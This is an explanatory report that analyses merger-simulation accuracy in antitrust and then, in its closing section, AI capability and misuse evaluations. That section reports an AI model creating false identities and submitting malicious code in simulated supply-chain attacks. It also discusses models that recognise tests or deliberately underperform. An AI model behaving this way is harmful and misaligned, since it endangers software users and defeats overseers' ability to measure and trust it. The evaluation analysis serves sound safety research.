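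Baker's proposal to let a GUPPI shift the burden of proof removes the reason for exempting screens from the justifications and sensitivity tests that Werden and colleagues reserved for evidence with significant weight. A GUPPI that only prompts an investigation can be quite inaccurate, because the investigation should catch the error, but one that shifts the burden can decide the case. If a court allowed that, the companies would have good reason to demand the same justifications and tests.

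If a screen wrongly flags a harmless merger, it delays the companies by some months and adds to their legal fees, but if it wrongly clears a harmful one, the agency may never look at that merger again. An agency that uses a rough test to close cases therefore needs to know how often the test misses harm, even if it never shows the results to a judge.

For decades, American courts have accepted a presumption of harm based on a calculation much simpler than merger simulation. The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so H&R Block's purchase of TaxACT, with shares of 16 and 13 percent, would have raised it by about 400 points. Since 2023 the agencies have presumed harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above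 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30 percent of the market. Even this presumption has an uncertain basis in economics. Nocke and Whinston, in *Concentration Screens for Horizontal Mergers*, argue that a screen for unilateral effects should be based only on the change in the index, not its level.

### What the American agencies have said

The agencies publish guidelines that explain to companies and courts how they analyze mergers. Judges often cite the guidelines but do not have to follow them. The 2010 guidelines said that the agencies did not treat merger simulation as conclusive, and that they gave more weight to whether their simulations consistently predicted substantial price increases than to what any single simulation predicted.

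Suppose an agency runs three simulations and gets price rises of 5, 9 and 14 percent. It does not know the size of the effect, but it has some reason to expect a substantial one. If the results are instead 14, 2 and minus 1 percent, it would be wrong to present only the 14 percent result in court. Agreement among the simulations is less reassuring if they all share a doubtful input, as McAfee's did in the Oracle case.

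The 2023 guidelines replaced the 2010 ones and discuss particular methods less. In them, the agencies give more weight to economic analysis that uses good data and rigorous methods, and acknowledge that suitable data or techniques may not exist. The agencies see models as a way to help assess how a merger would change firms' incentives, and do not expect them to represent reality perfectly. Ashton (2023), in *Comments for the Record*, noted that the draft was not legally binding.

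In early 2025, the FTC announced that the Biden administration's merger guidelines were still in effect, though many people had expected the new administration to drop them. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, argued that constant changes would damage the agencies' credibility. Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division also kept the guidelines and that Ferguson had rejected calls to bring back the 2010 version.

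### Letting the other side check

Froeb noted that the equivalent of journal peer review in a merger case is a rebuttal report, which may cost more than $100,000. The rebuttal is a real check only if its author can see the model and the data, which NERA could not do in the Dutch electricity case.

In an American trial, the rules of civil procedure require an expert to hand over a report with every opinion, the reasons for it and the data considered. Much of the data comes from competitors, who do not want the merging companies to learn their prices, so judges usually let outside lawyers and economists see confidential material that the companies' own managers cannot.

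The European Commission's 2011 best practices on economic evidence ask companies to explain their question, data and method, to report how robust their results are, and to supply the data and computer code so that officials can reproduce them. Officials can then change an assumption and rerun the analysis themselves, rather than rely on the company's claim that the assumption matters little. The Commission may give less weight to a submission that falls short of these standards. The UK's Competition Commission issued similar advice in 2009, which the Competition and Markets Authority adopted when it replaced that body.

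Giving the merging companies access to the Commission's models is harder, because those models often use data from the companies' rivals. The Commission sometimes provides a data room, where the companies' outside lawyers and economists can work with confidential data under supervision. These advisers promise not to reveal what they see, and officials remove confidential details from the advisers' report before it leaves the room. The CMA uses both data rooms and "confidentiality rings", which let named advisers see documents that their clients cannot. AI developers now have disclosure duties too, and they have similar secrets to protect.

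In the EU, merging companies have a binding right to see the final version of a model the Commission uses against them. In January 2013 the Commission blocked UPS, the American parcel company, from buying its Dutch rival TNT Express, relying partly on a statistical model of how prices varied with competition. UPS had seen and commented on earlier versions of the model, but the Commission did not send it the final version, which it had settled on about two months before the decision. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because UPS had been unable to defend itself properly, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2019. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better if it had seen the final model, not that it would have won.

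The Commission argued that merger reviews have tight deadlines, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. UPS gained little from its victory, since FedEx had bought TNT in 2016. But the Commission now knows it can lose a case by changing a model without telling the companies, even if the new version is better.

### Showing what drives the result

Data and code let a specialist check a model, but they do not help a judge who cannot run it. In academic economics, Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue in *Transparency in Structural Research* (2020) that a study is transparent if readers who doubt some of its assumptions can work out what they should conclude instead. Their 2017 article proposed a measure of how much an estimate would change if a particular feature of the data differed slightly from what the model assumes.

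The same idea works for the two glue brands. With a margin of 0.5 and a diversion ratio of 0.2, linear demand predicted a price rise of 6.25 percent and constant elasticity predicted 33 percent. For small changes in the diversion ratio D, the prediction changes by

m / (2(1 − D)²) with linear demand

m(1 − m) / (1 − m − D)² with constant elasticity

Each extra percentage point of diversion adds about 0.4 points to the linear prediction and about 2.8 points to the other. A judge who thinks the true ratio is 22 percent rather than 20 can add about 0.8 points to the linear prediction, or nearly 6 to the other, without running the model. The expert could publish the 0.4 and 2.8 figures without revealing any customer's or competitor's data.

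The shortcut becomes inaccurate when the disagreement is large. If the true diversion ratio is 30 percent, the shortcut gives a price rise of 61 percent with constant elasticity, while the full formula gives 75 percent. The economist then has to rerun the model. A critic who wants to test an assumption the economist didn't vary still needs the data and the code.

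## Do merger simulations predict what mergers do?

A critic with the data and code can test how much a simulation depends on its assumptions. Checking whether its prediction was right requires looking at prices after the merger has happened. Economists have done this for a few individual mergers since about 2000, with mixed results, and in 2026 for 101 mergers at once.

Correctly predicting whether prices will rise or fall is a weak test of a merger simulation, because a simulation without cost savings predicts a price rise for every merger of competitors. It is harder to predict how much prices will rise, or which of several mergers will raise them most.

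### How a retrospective tests a prediction

Prices can rise for reasons other than a merger, so in a merger retrospective, researchers compare price changes for the merging firms' products with those for similar products that the merger should not have affected. Suppose the two glue brands merged and their price rose 15 percent, from $10 to $11.50, while prices for a comparison group of hardware goods rose 5 percent. The estimated effect of the merger is the difference, 10 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The researchers then run a simulation on data from before the merger and compare its prediction with this estimate. Here the linear prediction of 6.25 percent would have been too low, and the constant-elasticity prediction of 33 percent much too high.

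Choosing the comparison group takes judgement. Rival glues have similar costs, but their makers may raise prices in response to the merger, which would make the merger's effect look too small. Paint avoids that problem, but its production costs may change for reasons that don't affect glue.

Few mergers can serve as tests. If an authority blocks a merger, as the European Commission did with Volvo and Scania, nobody can compare the predicted prices with actual ones. AT&T bought Time Warner, but Shapiro's model left out an arbitration offer that was meant to last seven years, so the fees Turner charged afterwards are a poor test of the model. Researchers also need detailed prices. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) observe in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* that most earlier retrospectives covered airlines, banks and hospitals, where a history of regulation had made prices public. They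 add that confidentiality orders cover many of the simulations prepared for litigation. Researchers therefore usually build their own simulation years later, when they already know what happened to prices.

The mergers that go ahead are not a random sample. Suppose a simulation predicts a 10 percent price rise for each of two mergers. The first would actually raise prices by 15 percent and the second by 3 percent, and the agency learns enough from company documents to block the first. Researchers can study only the second, so they conclude that the simulation predicted more than three times the true effect, even though its average prediction across both mergers was close to the true average of 9 percent.

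In *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) studied American mergers in packaged consumer goods systematically rather than picking famous ones, which reduced one kind of selection. The average effect on prices was between −0.6 and 1.0 percent, depending on the method, but the standard deviation was 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. They also estimated that the antitrust agencies act as if their rule were to challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6 percent. If so, the completed mergers are mostly ones that the agencies expected to raise prices by less than that.

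### Cereal, motor oil and syrup

The first comparisons of predictions with outcomes were encouraging. Budzinski and Ruhmer describe a study from 2000 in which Aviv Nevo simulated two mergers of breakfast cereal makers and predicted prices fairly close to the actual ones. But Nevo lacked detailed post-merger data, so he could compare them only informally. Joris Pinkse and Margaret Slade reported a close match for British beer, though the authorities prohibited one of the two mergers they simulated.

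Weinberg and Hosken made a more careful comparison in *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (2013). They chose two mergers that should have suited the method because both involved well-known brands in mature markets where no important competitor had recently arrived. In 1998 Pennzoil bought Quaker State, a rival brand of motor oil. In 1997 the owner of Mrs. Butterworth's breakfast syrup bought Log Cabin, which reduced the number of large national brands from three to two. They used data from supermarkets and discount stores, with the stores' own-label products as the comparison group.

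According to their 2008 draft, the motor oil merger raised the price of Pennzoil by 4 percent and of Quaker State by 8 percent relative to own-label oil. The simulations typically predicted increases of less than 5 percent. For syrup, they typically predicted increases of 5 to 20 percent, but the merger had no significant effect on prices. An agency that blocked every merger with a simulated price increase above 5 percent would, under most versions of the simulations, have blocked the syrup merger and allowed the motor oil merger.

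Weinberg and Hosken looked for the cause of the error by estimating demand again with data from after the mergers, but this explained only a small part of it. They also calculated that costs would have had to fall by about 18 percent to keep syrup prices where they were, which is hard to believe for a product made mostly of corn syrup and artificial flavouring. An economist could not have known from the pre-merger demand estimates that the syrup prediction would be so far out.

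Merger simulations can also underpredict price increases. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg 2011) examined Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands. The simulations predicted that prices for the merging firms' brands would rise by about 1 percent, but they rose by about 5 percent.

### Painkillers in Sweden

The most impressive prediction concerned GlaxoSmithKline's 2009 purchase of AstraZeneca's non-prescription painkiller business in Sweden. The two companies were the only sellers of paracetamol tablets there, so the main uncertainty was how many buyers would switch to ibuprofen or aspirin if the price went up. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven simulated the merger for the Swedish Competition Authority during its investigation, before anybody knew the outcome.

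They used two descriptions of demand. With "constant expenditures" demand, buyers remain about equally sensitive to price as the price rises. With "unit demand", they become more sensitive. The economists also tried two assumptions about competition: ordinary Bertrand pricing, and partial coordination, in which each firm gives its competitors' profits 75 percent as much weight as its own. Their predictions for the average price of paracetamol were as follows:

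| Demand and conduct | No cost savings | Marginal cost 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Constant expenditures, Bertrand | +34.0% | +4.7% |
| Constant expenditures, partial coordination | +28.4% | −0.1% |
| Unit demand, Bertrand | +12.9% | +1.6% |
| Unit demand, partial coordination | +16.1% | +9.0% |

The authority cleared the merger and wrote that the simulation did not show significant price increases. That result held only if the merger cut marginal costs by about a quarter, and there was no concrete evidence that it would. The authority also expected competition from new sellers, because Sweden was about to end the state pharmacy monopoly.

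*Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven 2016) reports that the merging firms raised their prices by 40 percent. According to a 2013 draft of the paper, this happened within a month and caused little controversy. The companies cut their packages from 30 tablets to 20 and lowered the package price only slightly. One of the bestselling products went from 41.5 kronor to 38.5, a rise of 39 percent per tablet. The medicines regulator had required smaller packages, and the companies blamed the extra cost. But aspirin makers had to shrink their packages too, and their prices rose by only about 11 percent. New competitors came late and had little effect.

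The economists had preferred the constant-expenditures version before the merger, partly because of the margins it implied. With Bertrand pricing, it implied an average margin of 49 percent, roughly in line with the companies' own cost figures, while the unit-demand version implied 16 percent. Werden and his co-authors could not agree on the value of comparing implied margins with company accounts, but in this case the comparison favoured the more accurate of the two forecasts.

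The predictions for individual firms and products were less accurate than the prediction for the average price rise. The preferred model predicted that GlaxoSmithKline's prices would rise by about 60 percent and AstraZeneca's by 21 percent, but the two rose by about the same percentage. It also predicted a rise of less than 1 percent for aspirin. A judge could have ignored these errors when deciding whether to block the merger, but not when calculating compensation for GlaxoSmithKline's customers.

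### Wrong demand

Economists can rarely tell from real mergers how much of a simulation's error comes from the assumed curvature of demand, because costs and competitors change at the same time. Miller and colleagues isolated this part of the error in artificial markets by assuming that the economist knew the elasticities exactly.

An agency using a 10 percent price rise as its threshold would have cleared far fewer harmful mergers and blocked far fewer harmless ones if it had exact measurements of pass-through. But overestimating pass-through makes the predicted price rise too high. Using pass-through only to choose among the standard demand forms worked better than ordinary simulation, even with measurement errors of up to 90 percent.

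The accuracy of upward pricing pressure also depends on the form of demand. In the artificial markets of *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (2024), the measure was too low under constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a common form, and doubling it improved the fit. An agency can make that correction only if it knows the form of demand.

Some of the error comes from choices that seem minor. To use logit demand, an economist has to decide how much of a product people might buy, including people who currently buy none. Weinberg and Hosken assumed that each person might eat one serving of syrup at home per month. When they assumed one serving a week, the predicted price rises for the two brands fell to 1.4 and 1.7 percent. With one serving a day, they fell below 1 percent, which is close to what happened. A larger potential market contains more people who buy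 nothing, so in the model, more of the customers a brand loses stop buying syrup instead of switching to the other brand. But the economists had no good reason to prefer one serving a day before they saw the outcome.

Poor assumptions about switching can also rank mergers in the wrong order. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* treats its review-based model of book buyers as the truth and examines the decisions an authority would make if it used simple logit instead. The authority would approve two hypothetical mergers that it should challenge, and challenge one that it should approve.

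### Wrong conduct

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulations of five American airline mergers from the 1980s with the fares passengers later paid. According to Weinberg and Hosken's summary, prices rose by 7 to 30 percent. The simulations predicted a rise in every case, but missed by an average of 9 or 11 percentage points, depending on the demand model. They also ranked the mergers badly by size of price rise. Northwest's merger with Republic had the largest predicted rise but the smallest actual one, while the largest actual rise followed Continental's merger with People Express, where the predicted rise was one of the smallest.

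Peters then added post-merger information, one factor at a time, to see what accounted for the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fare rose from $200 to $240. The simulation had predicted $215, and changes in demand and in the number of airlines explain another $5. The remaining $20 could mean that the airline's costs rose, or that the airlines competed less hard than the Bertrand model assumes. Peters concluded that conduct, meaning how firms compete, played an important part in the errors.

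An earlier draft of *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, covering six mergers, concluded that the change in ownership could explain a large part of the price changes, and that nobody should expect it to explain all of them. The published version concludes that standard methods "do not generally provide an accurate forecast". Both conclusions can be true, because a method can explain much of a price change and still be too inaccurate for an agency to use in deciding which mergers to block.

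Beer provides the clearest case of conduct that changed after a merger. Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in 2008, and prices then rose abruptly for both the new company and its larger competitor, Anheuser-Busch. In a 2017 study, Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg tested whether the merged firm's new incentives and a rival's usual reaction could explain the increases, and concluded that they could not. They estimated that prices were 6 to 8 percent higher than they would have been if the companies had kept competing as the Bertrand model assumes. The merger seems to have made it easier for the two large brewers to keep prices up together.

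An ordinary simulation could not have predicted this, even with perfect data on beer drinkers, because it assumes that firms compete the same way before and after the merger. Economists would call the brewers' behaviour a coordinated effect, which merger simulations leave out by design.

One response is to estimate how firms compete from past prices instead of assuming it. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* does this for the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. It uses a neural network to learn how airlines set fares on routes with different numbers of competitors, then predicts fares after the merger. The median predicted rise was 2.05 percent, compared with 1.45 percent from a standard Bertrand simulation. The actual rise, estimated by comparison with other routes, was 2.92 percent. The method also reduced the average squared error in predicted fares by more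 than 80 percent. But it needs data from many markets with different mixtures of competitors, which airlines' thousands of routes can provide. Sweden had only one market for painkillers and no record of what happened when paracetamol had a single seller.

Economists can sometimes improve predictions with a simpler change to the model. When Tesoro bought BP's Los Angeles refinery in 2013, gasoline prices there changed little, if at all. *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger* compares that outcome with the predictions of two models. The data rule out the price rise predicted by the standard Cournot model, but are consistent with the prediction of a version in which some small suppliers accept the market price. That version had also implied more plausible profit margins. As in Sweden, the model that explained margins better also predicted the merger's effect better, though two examples are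 too few to establish a general pattern.

### Costs and events outside the model

If a merger cuts costs and the simulation leaves this out, the predicted price rise will be too large. *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least...* gives a reason for caution about correcting this with a standard allowance for savings, like the one the EU's General Court wanted.

Companies propose a merger only if they expect it to be profitable enough. A merger that gives them a lot of power to raise prices can be profitable enough without any savings, but one that gives them little needs savings too. So even if savings and market power are unrelated among all possible mergers, the proposed mergers that add the most market power will tend to have the smallest savings. A standard allowance for savings would then be too generous to the most worrying mergers.

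Competitors can also change what they sell. After an airline merger, a rival that offers only connecting flights might start flying nonstop. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) models this choice. The airlines that already fly nonstop on a route are probably the ones best suited to doing so, so a simulation should not assume that other airlines could fly it nonstop as cheaply. Accounting for this difference materially changed the predicted effects of the mergers.

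A retrospective removes the effect of an event unrelated to the merger, such as a rise in the oil price, if the event affects the comparison group equally. The effect of ending the Swedish pharmacy monopoly was harder to remove, because it could have brought new competition in paracetamol while leaving aspirin largely unaffected. In such cases, an accurate forecast of the merger's effect can look wrong, and two errors can cancel out and make a poor forecast look accurate.

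### A hundred mergers

There had been so few tests that critics and defenders could each cite a case that supported their view. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual price changes for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than the mergers produced. But they were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than presumptions based on market structure or shortcuts that approximate a merger's effect.

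This is much stronger evidence about ranking than the reversed order in the syrup and motor oil study, which had two mergers, or in the airline study, which had five. The overprediction is harder to interpret because all 101 mergers went ahead. The sample leaves out mergers that an agency blocked or that the companies abandoned under pressure. As in the example of the two mergers, a simulation can look too pessimistic in such a sample even if it is accurate on average.

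Evidence from hospital mergers points in a similar direction. American insurers negotiate prices with hospitals, and economists have developed methods to predict how a merger would affect those negotiations. Balan and Brand (2015), in *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations*, link these methods to a revival in enforcement. After acting against one merger of hospitals or similar providers in eight years, the FTC acted against twelve between 2008 and early 2015. In 2017 the economist Christopher Garmon compared several screening tools with price changes after 28 hospital mergers. Upward pricing pressure and a measure of how much patients value having a hospital in their insurer's network were better than traditional concentration measures at flagging the mergers that deserved a closer look.

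Agreement between economists is weaker evidence. Andrews and Ormosi (2025), in *Merger simulations in EU merger control*, collected nearly 1,000 predicted prices from European Commission decisions. The companies' simulations did not consistently predict smaller price rises than the Commission's, and when both sides estimated demand statistically, their predictions tended to converge. Andrews and Ormosi hope that this will restore confidence in simulations, which have appeared less often in the Commission's decisions since the late 2010s. The findings do suggest that the companies' economists are not just choosing whatever assumptions produce a low number. But economists' predictions can also agree because both sides wrongly assume Bertrand pricing.

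### Models or natural experiments?

In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used mergers as a test case in a wider argument about economic research. They thought economists who study industries should look more often for events that resemble experiments, an approach that had brought progress in labour and development economics. They objected that it is hard to see which features of the data produce the answer in a complicated structural model. As Björnerstedt and Verboven summarise the argument, anyone who uses such models should at least provide evidence that they predict reasonably well.

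Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that retrospectives are useful for measuring what past mergers did, but that an authority often has to judge a merger with no close precedent. A structural model gives it a way to use evidence from past mergers to predict the effects of the new one. The dispute over Carlton's evidence in the AT&T trial was partly about whether Comcast's earlier merger was similar enough to AT&T's to be a useful guide.

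The syrup and motor oil mergers show why similarity is hard to judge. Both combined leading brands of a familiar product, and the syrup merger seemed more likely to raise prices because it left fewer large competitors. Anyone who used its outcome to predict the effect of the motor oil merger a year later would have wrongly expected no price rise. Predicting from past mergers, like predicting from a model, requires someone to assume which differences between markets matter, so it can mislead in much the same way.

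The two approaches are also less opposed than the debate makes them sound. Every retrospective in this section uses a natural experiment to test a structural model, and economists can do the same with events other than mergers. One study that Weinberg and Hosken cite used a large rise in the American beer tax to compare models of competition. The Bertrand model predicted the resulting prices well, and models of collusion did not. The tax rise came before Miller and Coors combined, so a model can pass such a test and still fail after a merger that changes how firms compete.

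### How much weight the record supports

Critics consider this record too weak to give simulations much weight as evidence. Weinberg and Hosken concluded in 2008 that the method was not reliable enough to play a primary role in enforcement, though they stressed that they had studied only two mergers. Budzinski and Ruhmer warned that exact figures create a false sense of precision. *A Net Present Value Approach to Merger Analysis* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that a simulation estimates the size of a price rise but not the probability that it will happen.

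Defenders of simulation answer that an authority has to base its decision on something, and that nobody has tested the alternatives any better. Leonard and Zona present simulation as a complement to company documents. Weinberg and Hosken themselves called the usual weighing of documents, market shares and opinions "largely subjective". Agencies do not normally publish numerical forecasts based on such evidence, so researchers cannot easily work out how often it leads to wrong predictions.

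The study of 101 mergers has largely settled that merger simulations do better than market-share rules, at least for the kind of goods sold in supermarkets. It gives an agency good reason to take a large predicted price rise seriously, but little reason to believe the exact figure. It is not much help in judging a model of software auctions or television contracts. There is still no such comparison between simulations and expert judgement.

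To get better evidence, Budzinski and Ruhmer suggested having several experts each submit a simulation of a real merger that was about to happen. The authority would not use the simulations in its decision, and researchers would later compare the predictions with the actual prices. Because the experts would not yet know the outcome, they could not adjust their assumptions to fit it, as an economist simulating the syrup merger today might be tempted to do. Such a tournament could also include numerical forecasts from lawyers and industry executives. It could not test predictions about mergers that authorities block.

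## What do capability evaluations and simulated misuse scenarios show?

Most AI evaluations record what a model has already done. If a model breaks into a test network in all twelve attempts, we don't need economic theory to establish that it can. It is harder to establish whether the result would hold for other networks and other attackers.

### Scores on set tasks

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did on several sets of hacking tasks. In the FrontierCyber challenges, the models worked on real software and hardware:

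| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than the older model at every difficulty level except the top one. It also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either there were few enough challenges for luck to matter, or the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI model.

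A score also depends on the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluator supplies. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured the effect of effort by running seven models on two simulated networks. It varied the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens required more money but no extra skill from the operator. It improved results by up to 59 percent, and the institute saw no sign of a limit to the gains.

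A passed test shows that a model has a capability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better prompt. An evaluator who reports that a model is safe because it failed should also report how hard anyone tried to make it succeed.

Even a high score may measure the wrong thing. Many cyber evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that AI models may soon solve nearly all of these exercises, which could then no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. RAND recommends tests in which someone defends the target.

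### A network with no planted way in

In a simulated misuse scenario, the model has to combine many such skills. The AI Security Institute builds mock company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

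The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks that range's planted weak route. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models did so on every completed run, without human help.

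GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run stopped by an unrelated fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its cyber ranges.

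Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 percent. These calculations account only for chance variation on the one network the institute tested, not for how much the success rate would vary between companies' networks.

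Parts of the set-up made the attack easier than a real one would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, and that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started in much the same position as an intruder who already has a foothold. Other features could have made the attack easier or harder. For example, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, so it offered fewer ways in but also less to search.

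The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, since they have done this much and might do more with a larger budget. But they might break into a smaller share of real companies than this, because a real company may have people who notice the attack and stop it.

The accidental head start matters for how OpenAI classifies the models. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and the institute thinks its own results support it. The results are strong evidence about what the model can do once it has some access, but weaker evidence about how it would get that access. The institute plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range.

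GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt on the institute's hardest network but solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. Each group of testers chose its own tasks and its own words for their difficulty. A regulator who saw only one of the results might have formed a very different view of the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model can attempt every step of breaking into a network because the whole task happens on computers. In biology, a person has to do the work by hand, so the risk depends on how much a model helps that person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this in the largest public trial of its kind.

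In a randomized trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

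The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. With one more success in the AI group, the two rates would have been almost identical.

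The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a difficult sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

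Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, one of the central tasks, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

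The help was much clearer on digital tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. If people cannot get the full benefit of a model even on digital tasks, the model's own score will overstate how much it helps them.

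Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why benchmark scores might not predict results in a laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the AI models more heavily did not do better at growing cells.

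A regulator should not treat the laboratory result as a permanent limit. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better to beginners. The trial also left out some obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and added others, such as a ban on studying at home, so a determined attacker would face a different mix. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

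Before the trial's results came in, a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The panel overestimated how often the novices would succeed overall and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them. This matters because most AI risk models depend on estimates from similar panels.

### Behaviour, and models that recognise tests

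In a behavioural test, the evaluator places a model in a situation where it could do something harmful and records how often it does. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such test by the AI Security Institute. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra created false identities and submitted such code to simulated open-source projects.

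The 29.2 percent is a share of the simulations that the institute chose to run, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to attack anybody in ordinary use. If the institute had added an equal number of simulations that were unlikely to elicit misbehavior, the figure might have halved without any change in the model. Such percentages are more useful for comparing two models on the same simulations.

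Simulations can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. In an invented example, an evaluator runs 1,000 simulations. The model recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves well in all 900, but does something harmful in 30 of the other 100. The evaluator reports a rate of 3 percent, although the model misbehaves 30 percent of the time when it does not recognise a test. If a new version recognised 99 percent of the tests and still misbehaved in 30 percent of the rest, the reported rate would fall to 0.3 percent even though the model was no safer.

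Simulations can also overstate the risk, because a model that takes a simulation for a game might do things there that it would not do to a real company. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability evaluation, which is another reason to give failures less weight than successes. Evaluators can make their simulations more realistic and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is certain to work, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

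### From a test score to expected damage

To get from such results to an estimate of harm, an analyst needs an AI risk model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a common form of the calculation, for one type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst calculates the expected loss once with AI and once without it, and the difference is the harm due to AI. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 50 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $5 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 6 percent, the expected loss rises to $15 million a year, so the harm due to AI is $10 million a year.

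An analyst can estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps. An attacker with a 38 percent chance at each of four steps has about a 2 percent chance of completing all four. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to about 6 percent. A fairly small improvement at each step can therefore triple the number of successful attacks.

The non-profit SaferAI has developed this approach in the most detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general method. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It takes the possible attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and estimates the risk without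 AI from past incidents and expert review.

They then had to turn test scores into probabilities. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they measured difficulty by the fastest human team's time. An expert would look at one task and imagine attackers with unrestricted access to an AI model that could solve that task and every easier one. The expert then estimated how likely those attackers would be to get through a particular step.

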